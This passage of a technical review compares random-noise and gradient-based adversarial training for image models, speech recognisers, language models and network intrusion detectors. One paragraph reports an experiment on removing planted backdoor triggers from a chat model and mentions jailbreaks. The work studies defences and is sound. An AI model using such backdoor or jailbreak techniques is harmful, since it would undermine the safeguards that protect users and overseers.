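After ordinary training, the transformer did slightly better under AutoAttack with a tiny budget of 0.001, at 22.1% compared with 17.8%. At 4/255 both scored zero. Bai's group then trained both adversarially with a one-step attack at 4/255, and the transformer was again ahead. But the networks still used different activation functions. ResNets normally use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Bai and colleagues put GELU into the ResNet-50 and repeated the adversarial training:

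| Network | Activation | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

That one change removed the whole gap, and the result is more convincing than most in this field because it holds under AutoAttack. Each network still needed its own training recipe. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and was unstable with its strong augmentation. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe reduced its accuracy under PGD-100 from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the level of the ReLU ResNet. With each network's usual activation, a comparison would therefore show no advantage for transformers if both used the ResNet recipe, but an advantage of eight points if each used its own.

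Bai's group also tried an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto the image, covering at most 10% of its area. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. This gap came from augmentation. Training the ResNet-50 with CutMix, which replaces a random rectangle of the image with part of another image, raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

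Training on random changes can therefore protect against an attack without computing attack gradients. The likely reason is that a random CutMix rectangle looks a lot like an adversarial patch, since both replace part of the image with misleading content. Random pixel noise almost never resembles an FGSM perturbation this closely.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The most recent comparison that includes noise training, *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026), tested three image networks that contain Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a fixed activation function. A KAN layer instead applies a separate learned curve to each input and adds up the results. Of the three networks, KAN-Mixers is a version of the MLP-Mixer, while KANICE and PoolKANNeXt combine KAN layers with convolutions.

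They compared PGD-10 adversarial training with randomised smoothing, which has two parts. The developer trains on fresh Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.25, and at test time the network classifies 64 noisy copies of each image and takes a majority vote. Accuracy under PGD-50 with a stated budget of 8/255, averaged over five runs, was as follows, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Undefended | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
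|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KAN-Mixers | 7.60 | 25.41 | 41.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | KANICE | 6.31 | 34.83 | 37.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | PoolKANNeXt | 2.36 | 11.52 | 54.61 |
| SVHN | KAN-Mixers | 24.89 | 56.22 | 68.90 |
| SVHN | KANICE | 37.88 | 51.46 | 51.00 |
| SVHN | PoolKANNeXt | 11.86 | 43.30 | 63.03 |

The benefit of noise seems to depend heavily on the network, but which network gains more varies by dataset. Smoothing added 29 points for KANICE and 9 for PoolKANNeXt on CIFAR-10, but 14 for KANICE and 31 for PoolKANNeXt on SVHN. The networks also used different learning rates and trained for different lengths, with 200 epochs for KANICE, 50 for KAN-Mixers and 30 for PoolKANNeXt. When noise is drawn afresh each epoch, training for more epochs exposes the network to more noisy versions of each image.

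The attack seems to have been weaker than its stated budget. The undefended KANICE network kept 37.88% accuracy on SVHN, while the ordinary network in Robey's experiments kept 2.72%. The smoothed PoolKANNeXt classified 86.37% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly despite noise of 0.25, while Ford's network classified 77.5% correctly with noise of only 0.15. Adversarial training also hardly reduced clean accuracy. These results would make sense if Meymani and Razavi-Far applied the budget and the noise after normalising the images, which divides CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 0.25. The real budget would then be about 2/255 and the real noise about 0.06.

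The attack was also poorly suited to testing smoothing in particular. Meymani and Razavi-Far computed the perturbations from the base network's gradients and then evaluated the smoothed network, so the attack took little account of its vote. They also ran an adaptive version of PGD that averages over random draws. It was no more damaging, but it used only three draws, compared with Dziedzic and Krishnan's ten.

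Smoothing looked best under the C&W attack, where KAN-Mixers scored 72.58% on SVHN, compared with 61.75% after adversarial training and 72.09% with no defense. C&W has no fixed budget, so when an undefended network scores this high against it, the search has probably failed, and the result is weak evidence about smoothing.

The benchmark doesn't include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether KAN layers make noise training more or less useful. Earlier studies that Meymani and Razavi-Far review reach different conclusions even about whether KANs are more robust than ordinary networks when neither has a defence. In one study, on traffic signs, smoothing often protected both KANs and ordinary networks better than adversarial training did. That is consistent with the idea that the dataset and the attack matter more than the KAN layers.

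In a smaller test, Preble and colleagues repeated their structured-noise experiment on a vision transformer with CIFAR-10, adding the noise to the output of its first block. They found that structured noise may improve the transformer's robustness too, and that stronger attacks required stronger noise. As with their convolutional network, the noise was added inside the model, so the result does not isolate the effect of training on noisy inputs.

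### Possible explanations

Capacity is the most obvious possible explanation for differences between architectures, since a larger network has more room to learn both the images and their perturbed versions. Tang's group found that larger networks were more robust in most families, though not in some lightweight ones. But size leaves much of the difference unexplained. Two of their convolutional networks, WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, have almost the same number of weights and almost the same clean accuracy, but scored 36.6 and 23.7 respectively under PGD at 0.5/255. None of these networks was trained on noise. Among networks that were, AlexNet-8 trained more reliably than LeNet-5 but was no more robust to attack, though the two differ in much more than size.

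The best evidence is for the smoothness of the activation function, because Bai's group changed only that in the ResNet-50. However, they tested adversarial training, and the effect on noise training could be different. A smooth activation adds curvature to the output scores, which changes what the curvature penalty of noise training acts on. Training the same network on noise with ReLU and with GELU would show whether this matters and would take little compute.

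The effect of built-in assumptions about images is harder to isolate. Tang and colleagues found that the Swin Transformer, which limits attention to small windows and builds up the image in stages, behaved more like a convolutional network than like other transformers, handling natural damage better and attacks worse. They suggest that its local windows are the reason, but Swin differs from other transformers in several ways. In Bai's matched pair, the GELU ResNet-50 and the transformer ended up equal, which is evidence against convolution having a large effect on adversarial training.

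Networks with larger input images also seem to be less robust to attack. Tang's group found this in a sample of 150 small variations of three base networks, which differed in input size but had the same depth, filter size and width. This agrees with the square-root law for linear classifiers. The effect of input size on robustness to natural damage was unclear.

Pooling, the step that condenses neighbouring values into one, shows why a network that handles noise well may still be easy to attack. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared many pretrained vision models under Gaussian noise and found that average pooling handles it better than max pooling, which keeps only the largest value. Suppose four neighbouring values are equal and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average stays unbiased, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/2$, while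 their maximum rises by about $1.03\,\sigma$ on average. An attacker who can raise all four values by $\epsilon$ shifts both the average and the maximum by $\epsilon$, so average pooling gives no protection against this attack.

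## Speech recognition and language models

Few of the image experiments isolate the effect of the attack gradient, because the networks they compare usually also differ in the size of the noise, the labels or the length of training. Sun, Yeh and colleagues came closer in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018). They trained a speech recogniser on FGSM examples, and when they replaced each sign of the gradient with a random plus or minus 1, most of the benefit disappeared. When researchers made a similar swap in language models, random noise did about as well as gradient-based noise. Both results concern accuracy on ordinary or naturally noisy data, so they provide little evidence about resistance to attacks.

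### Random signs in speech recognition

Sun's group trained a convolutional network to identify speech sounds from 440 numbers describing the sound in 40 frequency bands over 11 consecutive time frames. The training data came from Aurora-4, a set of 7,138 spoken sentences with various background noises and two kinds of microphone. For each batch, they updated the weights on the original inputs, computed FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.3, and updated the weights again on the perturbed inputs.

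This lowered the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong, from 11.05% to 9.49%. Sun and colleagues then added teacher-student training, in which the network also learns to match the outputs of a second network that receives a clean recording of the same speech. They tested random signs only in this combination. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| Training | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Noise and different microphone | All |
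|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| Teacher-student | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher-student and FGSM | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |
| Teacher-student and random signs | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |

With the same amount of training data and perturbations of the same size, FGSM lowered the overall error rate by 1.20 points and random signs lowered it by 0.22. Random signs helped only on the hardest group of recordings and slightly raised the error rate on the other three. They probably helped less than FGSM because a random set of signs is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, as it is for images.

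The comparison slightly favours FGSM, because Sun and colleagues chose the budget of 0.3 that worked best for FGSM on their development data, and a different budget might have suited random signs better. Even so, random signs would have saved little computation. In units of one forward pass, as before, the two weight updates take 6 and the FGSM gradient adds 2, so dropping the gradient saves a quarter of the computation.

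The test recordings were either clean or affected by background noise, a different microphone or both, and none were adversarial. Sun's group wanted to improve recognition in noisy places. They mention an attack in which a nearly inaudible change makes a recogniser transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice, but they did not test their networks against it. Their FGSM perturbations also differ from anything such an attacker could produce, because the program perturbs each 11-frame window separately, while neighbouring windows of a real recording share most of their frames.

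### Discrete words and continuous noise

The mismatch between training noise and real attacks is larger for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. An attacker can replace a word, misspell it or add a sentence, but can't shift a word's embedding slightly. Noise training makes small random changes of this kind to the embeddings or to the hidden states, which are the values that later layers compute from them.

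Gradient methods have the same limitation. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that tokenisation is not differentiable, so an attacker can't follow a gradient directly to a new text. Developers who want to do adversarial training without searching over words therefore perturb the embeddings. Nearly all the perturbed embeddings match no token, so the model trains mostly on inputs that an attacker couldn't type.

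The edits an attacker can make may also lie far outside the region that training covers. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) give the example of "card", which is one token. Deleting the "a" splits it into two tokens, "c" and "rd", with different embeddings, and shifts every later token by one position. When they plotted the embeddings of edited sentences, most sentences with a changed word stayed near the original, but many with a changed letter did not. A perturbation budget measured in embedding space is therefore a poor guide to how many real edits a model can withstand.

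### From SMART to RAPT

The main gradient method in this comparison is SMART, which Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, designed for fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer adapts a pretrained language model to a particular task. Let $x$ be the embeddings of a text, $f(x)$ the model's output probabilities, and $D$ a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. SMART adds a penalty to the usual loss:

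$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \right]$$

The penalty compares the perturbed output with the clean output rather than with the correct label, so it rewards the model for stable outputs. In practice, one gradient step approximates the maximum. SMART includes a second penalty that keeps the model's outputs from changing too much between updates.

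Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the maximum over perturbations with a single draw of normal or uniform noise and called the method R3F. By their count, a training step takes as much computation as 4 forward passes, compared with 3 for ordinary fine-tuning and at least 6 for SMART. On MNLI, a large dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large's median accuracy over ten runs was 91.10% with R3F and 90.85% with SMART.

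RAPT, from Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi (2021), in *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization*, moves the noise deeper into the model. They used BERT-base, a smaller language model with 12 layers. For each batch, the program takes these steps:

1. Pick a layer $r$ at random from the first three.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $\delta_r$ and rescale it so that its largest component has size $\eta$, usually 2.
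3. Compute the model's output without noise, and again with the noise added to the hidden states of layer $r$.
4. Update the weights to lower the task loss plus the difference between the two outputs.

The objective is the same as SMART's without the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x+\delta_r),\, f(x)\big) \right]$$

Here $x+\delta_r$ means that the noise enters at layer $r$, and $\alpha$ is 1. On MNLI, RAPT reached 85.3% accuracy after 280 minutes of training, compared with 84.7% after 370 minutes for SMART and 84.1% after 220 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. RAPT therefore took 24% less time than SMART but 27% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

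RAPT's accuracy gain over SMART is doubtful because Pereira and colleagues ran SMART themselves and got a lower score than its developers, Jiang and colleagues, had reported. With the same model and dataset, Jiang's team scored 85.6% with SMART, and 85.4% without the second penalty, which Pereira's formula for SMART also omits. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.5% in Jiang's tests, so SMART gained 1.1 points there, almost the same as RAPT's gain of 1.2. The time saving is easier to believe, since RAPT needs no gradient step to find the noise.

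The choice of layer seems to matter little. With noise on the embeddings alone, RAPT scored 85.2% on MNLI, one of the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Its average over eight GLUE tasks was slightly lower than the multi-layer version's on the development data and slightly higher on the test data.

The comparison between RAPT and SMART is also much less controlled than the one in speech recognition. Pereira's group gave SMART's perturbations a size of 0.00001 and usually gave RAPT's a size of 2, 200,000 times as large. Pointing every component of SMART's perturbation along the gradient can't make up for this difference, because by the square-root law it multiplies the effect by only about 300 for a text of 128 tokens in BERT-base. SMART's perturbation left the similarities between the embedding of "country" and those of related words almost unchanged, while RAPT's noise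 clearly lowered the similarities between their hidden states. The comparison therefore shows that large random noise can regularise a language model as well as tiny gradient noise does, but not what happens when both are the same size.

### Accuracy on hard questions

Pereira and colleagues say that RAPT improves robustness, but they tested it only on GLUE, without any attack or separate robustness test. Aghajanyan and colleagues likewise judged R3F by accuracy. A higher score on such tests shows that a model makes fewer mistakes on sentences that weren't chosen to target its weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well the model withstands an attacker who searches for the remaining mistakes.

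If each word in a 20-word text has five acceptable substitutes, the text has $6^{20}$ possible versions, or about 3.7 million billion, including the original. A model that misclassifies one version in a million would almost certainly get a perfect score on a thousand random versions, but an attacker would have about 3.7 billion successful attacks to look for. Robey's image networks showed the same gap between average and worst-case performance.

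A good score on a harder test set doesn't show that a model can withstand attacks designed against it. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART's robustness on ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that annotators wrote and that fooled earlier models. With RoBERTa-large, SMART scored 57.1% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.7%. But the pairs were written before SMART existed, and the models had trained on other examples from ANLI. The score measures how well SMART learned a difficult task, and an attacker who studied the finished model could still find new errors.

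Adversarial examples transferred from other models are a better test, though a weaker one than a new attack on the model being tested. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) built such a set by attacking models based on BERT and RoBERTa. It found that models with high scores on ordinary GLUE were still vulnerable, and that SMART and FreeLB, another method that adds gradient noise to embeddings, were particularly helpful for RoBERTa. *InfoBERT* (2020) also reports that FreeLB greatly improved robustness on adversarial text. Gradient noise in embeddings can therefore help against real changes to the words, even though the two differ. RAPT may help too, but its GLUE scores are not evidence that it does.

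### Random noise in hidden layers

Casper and colleagues ran a better control. In latent adversarial training, an attack perturbs a model's hidden states instead of its input. Writing the model as a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

A real attacker can't perturb the hidden states directly, but Casper's group hoped that doing so in training would make it easier to find errors that are hard to find by changing the input, and that removing them would also protect against attacks the developer had not foreseen. As a control, they trained with random perturbations of the hidden states with the same norm as the adversarial ones. They ran each method at several perturbation sizes and plotted clean performance against robustness. They show the results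 for random noise only in these plots, so the size of its effect is hard to judge.

The first model, the image classifier ResNet-50, was tested on ImageNet photographs altered by 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. Latent adversarial training gave all the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, outperforming both random noise and adversarial training on the input. In this test, adversarial training on the input often made the network less robust.

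Casper and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people getting injured, then tested it on adversarial texts that people had written for an earlier project. Latent adversarial training did best where clean and robust performance were both fairly high, but they say it did not always beat random noise or adversarial training on the embeddings. Its improvement in the overall trade-off was only 1.1% greater than that of adversarial training on the embeddings. The advantage of gradient noise was therefore much less clear for this model than for the image classifier.

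Casper and colleagues tried to make the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat forget undesirable text and some planted trigger phrases, each of which set off a fixed string of nonsense. They mostly compare the two adversarial methods here. Their main reported finding about random noise is that it sometimes strengthened the model's response to the triggers, as both adversarial methods also did. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to ignore its safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether random noise would protect against them.

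### Noise baselines in newer language models

Cohen and colleagues compared random and gradient noise in several newer language models, fine-tuned on small datasets. Most used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The random baseline was NEFTune, a 2023 method that adds uniform noise to the embeddings. Their own method, SDBN, takes one FGSM step on the embeddings, with a budget of 0.0001. They also tested FreeLB, SMART and EDA. EDA, which makes random edits to the words, is the closest text equivalent to fixed perturbations, since the program edits the training texts once and reuses them in every epoch.

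The next table gives scores on texts with random typos or word changes, using the first kind of noise reported for each model and task. The scores are accuracy for BLESS, the share of exactly correct answers for SQuAD, and word overlap with the correct answer for TweetQA, all in percent. The last column covers two other versions of SDBN that train on harmful edits instead of noise.

| Model, task and test noise | Ordinary | Random noise (NEFTune) | Random edits (EDA) | Gradient noise | Harmful edits |
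|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, BLESS, deleted letter | 60.7 | 61.2 | – | 60.8 (SDBN) | 65.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3, SQuAD, deleted letter | 51.6 | 51.5 | – | 54.1 (SDBN) | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, SQuAD, swapped words | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.4 | 31.6 (FreeLB) | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, TweetQA, keyboard typo | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 43.9 (SMART) | 50.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TweetQA, deleted letter | 51.6 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 60.6 (FreeLB) | 65.6 |
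| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD, keyboard typo | 47.4 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 49.3 (FreeLB) | 69.0 |

Random noise had little effect on most models except LLaMA-2-7B, where it raised the score by 3.6 points for deleted letters but lowered it by 1.8 points for deleted words. Qwen-2.5-7B gained half a point, which is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about 3 points.

Gradient noise did better on three rows of the table and random noise on the other three, though random noise never led by much. Gradient noise was less predictable. With LLaMA-3.2-1B on swapped words, SMART scored only 28.4%, four points below ordinary training. Gradient noise had its clearest advantage on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. Cohen's group report that, with DeBERTa-v3 and 1,000 training examples, SDBN beat both ordinary training and NEFTune by 3 to 8 points when they made one change per sentence.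 For BERT-base, they compare SDBN only with ordinary training.

They also found that gradient noise worked far better on the embeddings than deeper in the model. On Banking77, BERT-base reached 57.6% accuracy with noise on its embeddings, but under 7% with noise in any of the three deeper layers they tried. This is hard to reconcile with the results of RAPT and latent adversarial training, which both worked well in early layers. Perturbation size may explain the difference, because a size that suits embeddings may be far too large for a hidden layer.

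Cohen and colleagues chose the kinds of test noise in advance instead of searching for the edits that would most damage each model. Neither they nor Pereira's group nor Casper's group ran a search-based text attack on a language model trained with random noise. Running the same word-substitution attack on a model trained with NEFTune and one trained with FreeLB would directly test whether random noise can replace gradient noise as a defense against an attacker.

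The best results in the table come from training on actual edits. For BLESS, the program picks a type of typo at random, applies it at every position in the text, and uses the gradient $g$ to choose the most harmful version:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \; g \cdot \big(E(z) - E(x)\big)$$

where $E$ gives the embeddings of a text. This is a discrete version of FGSM, and it raised accuracy on deleted letters by 4.5 points, while SDBN's continuous noise raised it by 0.2.

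For the question-answering models, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write five or ten altered versions of each training text, then trained on the version with the highest loss. Finding that version takes one forward pass per version and no attack gradient. A LoRA training step with this method took 212 milliseconds, not counting the time GPT-5.2 needed to write the versions, compared with 163 for SDBN and 116 for ordinary training.

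The gains are large, but they may not come from choosing the worst version. The example Cohen's group printed contains typos much like those in the tests, and Qwen-2.5-7B also improved on clean questions, from 58.0% to 72.8%. The group did not report a control that trains on one of the GPT-5.2 versions chosen at random, which would separate the effect of picking the most harmful edit from the effect of seeing varied text.

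## Network intrusion detection with neural networks and decision trees

An intrusion detector reads records of network traffic and flags the ones that look like part of a cyber-attack. Each record describes a flow (the packets that two machines exchange over one connection) with numbers such as its duration and categories such as its protocol. Many detectors are built from decision trees, which lack the gradients that FGSM and PGD training need, so developers can't apply those methods to them directly. As with text, many small changes to a traffic record produce something that no attacker could send.

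A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches an answer. A small change to the input usually crosses no threshold and leaves the answer unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The same is true when many trees are averaged or added, because a sum of step functions is still a step function. Gradient boosting, a common way to build tree ensembles, does use gradients, but with respect to the model's output scores, not its inputs. Random perturbations need no gradient, so they work with trees as they are.

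### Records that must stay valid

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on intrusion detectors, illustrate the problem using Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, the packets of a Slowloris flow arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that is idle for more than 30 seconds. An attacker could change the shortest and longest gaps to 22 and 28 seconds and still do harm. With gaps of 18 and 32 seconds, the server would close the connection. A record with a shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest gap of 24 seconds is impossible. A detector might mistake all three records for benign traffic, but only the first is a threat.

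The review warns that training on unrealistic records may teach a detector distorted patterns and make it worse on ordinary traffic. The effect probably depends on the task. In a doctoral thesis, Dyrmishi tested whether unrealistic adversarial examples can protect models against realistic ones, and the results differed across text classification, botnet detection and malware detection.

### Adaptative perturbation patterns

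Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, proposed a method called A2PM that tries to keep perturbed records realistic. It changes only malicious flows, in these steps:

1. For each type of cyber-attack, record the minimum $m$ and maximum $M$ of every numerical feature, and every combination of categories that occurs.
2. Pick numerical features at random, each with a probability of 0.6.
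3. For each one, draw a random $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and change the value by $(M - m)\,\varepsilon$. The direction is random, except that a value at the minimum always rises and a value at the maximum always falls. Clip the result to the range from $m$ to $M$.
4. With a probability of 0.4, replace the categories with another combination from the same type of cyber-attack, keeping the port and protocol fixed.

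The choice of features to change and the direction of each change are therefore random, while the data determine the size of the changes and the permitted combinations. The detector has no influence on the training copies. *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023), a master's thesis on the same experiments, describes them as simple perturbations fitted to the training set alone, with one copy per malicious flow. This is much closer to Chernyak's method with a single fixed copy than to adversarial training, although Vitorino calls it that.

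The test attack does use the detector's output. The program perturbs the malicious test flows, runs the detector on them and tries again with those still classified correctly, for up to 50 rounds. The output determines which flows need another attempt but not how to change them, so the attack is a random search. Repeated attempts make it much harsher than a single noisy copy. If each attempt were independent and had a 2% chance of success, 64% of flows would evade the detector within 50 attempts. With a 0.1% chance, 5% would.

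Random search would fail against most image classifiers at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, but it works here because the changes are large and there are few features. A2PM moves a value by 10% to 30% of its range within the class, while 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. In the equal-weight linear example, FGSM's advantage over uniform noise falls from a factor of 96 to 13 with 58 features and to 4.9 with eight.

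A detector trained on A2PM's perturbations may do well against A2PM but still fail against an attacker who searches more cleverly, as with networks trained and tested with FGSM.

A2PM doesn't guarantee valid records either, because it changes each numerical feature separately. The 2022 paper presents an altered Slowloris flow as a realistic example. The original flow lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, or nine packets, which fits its average gap of 13.6 seconds. The altered flow lasts 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, or 5.1 packets. Five packets would be about 30 seconds apart, but the listed average gap is 19.4 seconds, so no real flow could have these values. Still, A2PM avoids some cruder errors. JSMA, an attack designed for images, gave the same flow two destination ports at once.

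### Results on enterprise and IoT traffic

Vitorino's group trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers. They used two datasets of just over a million flows each. CIC-IDS2017 comes from an enterprise network with 25 users and has 58 numerical and 25 categorical features. IoT-23 contains malware traffic from internet-connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT) and has 8 numerical and 34 categorical features.

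The experiments used two versions of the attack. The goal of the targeted version is to get malicious flows classified as benign, while in the untargeted version any misclassification counts as a success, including the wrong type of cyber-attack. The table shows accuracy on malicious flows for up to 50 rounds.

| Data and attack | Detector | Ordinary training | Training with perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
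| Enterprise, targeted | Neural network | Fell from over 99% to a very low level | Detected most altered flows |
| Enterprise, targeted | Random forest | Fell from over 99% to a very low level | Stayed at 99.91% |
| Enterprise, untargeted | Both | Fell by about 99% | Fell by less than 2% per round |
| IoT, targeted | Neural network | Below 50% from round 43 | Higher, but many flows still evaded detection |
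| IoT, targeted | Random forest | Levelled off at about 86% | Stayed above 99% |
| IoT, untargeted | Neural network | Kept falling after round 5, by another 48% | No considerable improvement |
| IoT, untargeted | Random forest | Began to level off at round 5 | No considerable improvement |

On the enterprise data, the attack broke the original forest almost completely, but adding one randomly perturbed copy of each malicious flow to the training data made the attack harmless. No experiment with plain noise on images came close to this improvement. The untargeted result is less clear, because losing just under 2% per round could still remove most of the accuracy over 50 rounds.

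On an eight-core machine, A2PM produced ten altered flows in 1.7 milliseconds for the enterprise data and 2.4 milliseconds for the IoT data. At those rates, copying all the malicious flows in the training sets would take about 32 seconds for the enterprise data and 94 seconds for the IoT data. The copies enlarge the training sets by 23% and 54%, respectively, so the extra training probably takes longer than making the copies.

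### Why a tree's threshold may not move

A detector that did not improve under the untargeted IoT attack may already have been robust, or it may have been vulnerable and the copies failed to help. A small example shows how both can happen with a decision tree.

Suppose a decision tree classifies flows using only the average gap between packets. Benign flows have gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and malicious flows have gaps of 7, 8 and 11. The tree puts its threshold at 5, halfway between the closest flows of the two classes. The malicious gaps span 4 seconds, so A2PM changes each by 0.4 to 1.2 seconds, and it never lowers one below 7. The tree is already robust to these changes, since it still classifies every altered flow as malicious. Adding the altered flows to the training data doesn't improve the tree, because the closest malicious flow is still at 7 and the threshold stays at 5.

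A classifier with a smooth boundary would respond to the same copies. Take a logistic classifier that gives a flow with gap $x$ a probability of being malicious of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-b)}}$$

with its boundary at $b = 5$. For a malicious flow, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is $1-p$, which is 0.12 for the flow at 7 and 0.07 for a copy at 7.6. It is never exactly zero, so every malicious copy pushes the boundary a little further towards the benign flows, even if the classifier already gets the copy right.

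Now suppose the benign gaps are 6 and 7 and the malicious gaps are 2, 3 and 11. The tree needs two thresholds, at 4.5 and 9, and classifies everything between them as benign. The malicious gaps span 9 seconds, so A2PM changes them by 0.9 to 2.7 seconds. If it raises the gap of 3, the result lies between 3.9 and 5.7, and the tree misclassifies two thirds of that range as benign. One training copy at 5.5 would move the lower threshold to 5.75, and the tree would then classify the whole range correctly. But if no copy landed between 3 and 6, the threshold would stay at 4.5 and the tree would remain as vulnerable as before.

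With hundreds of thousands of copies, some will almost certainly land in any wide gap along a single feature, but the copies are less likely to cover every gap in the combinations of several features.

On the IoT data, the neural network was clearly vulnerable, since its accuracy kept falling under the untargeted attack, but it did not gain from training on perturbed inputs. The random forest may already have been more robust, and Vitorino and colleagues suggest that this may be an inherent advantage of tree-based detectors on IoT traffic. But accuracy can also level off because a random search has run out of useful variations, and on the enterprise data the first round of the targeted attack lowered the forest's accuracy by about 33%, compared with 15% for the neural network.

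The results may depend more on the features than on the model. Only 8 of the 42 IoT features are numerical, and A2PM replaces categorical values only with combinations that already occur in the data. Altered IoT flows may therefore look much like existing ones, which would weaken the attack and make the training copies less informative.

### Four tree-based detectors

A follow-up study, *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), used some of the same IoT data and gives more reason to doubt that trees are inherently robust. It tested four tree ensembles: a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and an isolation forest. XGBoost and LightGBM use gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An isolation forest, which doesn't use labels, splits the data at random and flags records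 that are easy to separate from the rest.

The group again made one perturbed copy of each malicious training flow and allowed the attack up to 30 attempts per flow. They used the same IoT-23 recordings and added Bot-IoT, a dataset of traffic from a simulated botnet and other cyber-attacks. In one task the detectors only separated malicious flows from benign ones, and in the other they also classified the type of cyber-attack. The next table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

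| Detector | Data and task | Ordinary training | Training with perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Bot-IoT, type of cyber-attack | About 65 untargeted, 87.50 targeted | 99.98 |
| XGBoost | IoT-23, malicious or benign | 68.35 | Significantly higher |
| LightGBM | Bot-IoT, malicious or benign | 26.04 | Over 97 |
| Isolation forest | Bot-IoT, malicious or benign | 34.31 | Higher, but not consistently over 97 |
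| Isolation forest | IoT-23, malicious or benign | At least 68.35 | 99.98 |

Most of these detectors were vulnerable and gained a lot from training on random perturbations. LightGBM was the weakest. Its accuracy at identifying the type of cyber-attack in IoT-23 fell to 32.11% under the untargeted attack and 57.78% under the targeted one. A detector's robustness can also depend on the attacker's goal. On Bot-IoT, XGBoost kept 97.14% accuracy under the targeted attack, which left little room for improvement, but only about 65% under the untargeted one.

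The accuracy figures leave out benign flows, so a detector that labelled every flow malicious would score 100% on the simpler task. Only 477 of the 668,522 Bot-IoT flows are benign, and the perturbed copies add more malicious ones, which could bias a detector towards labelling flows malicious. Vitorino and colleagues chose the detectors' settings using the F1 score, though, which penalises false alarms. Comparing false-alarm rates before and after the added training would show whether any of the gain came from flagging too many flows.

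The isolation forest's gain is also hard to explain. It doesn't learn from labels, so the copies can only change the mix of flows it builds its trees from, not train it to treat altered flows as malicious.

Neither study shows whether random copies work as well as adversarial training. To test this, the group would have to run the full attack on the training flows, add the successful adversarial flows to the training data, and repeat this as the detector changes. The attack needs only the detector's outputs, so this is possible for trees, though slower than making one random copy. The review by Vitorino and colleagues also lists defences built specifically for trees, some that strengthen a whole ensemble at once and others that work on one tree at a time, but the experiments did not compare A2PM with any of them.

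### Very small detectors

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) compares a decision tree with three small neural networks on traffic from industrial devices. None of the detectors trained on perturbed records, so the study measures only how vulnerable each type is without such training. All four take up less than 8 kilobytes. The tree trained in 0.20 seconds, and the slowest network, an LSTM (a type of network that reads its inputs in sequence), took 85 seconds.

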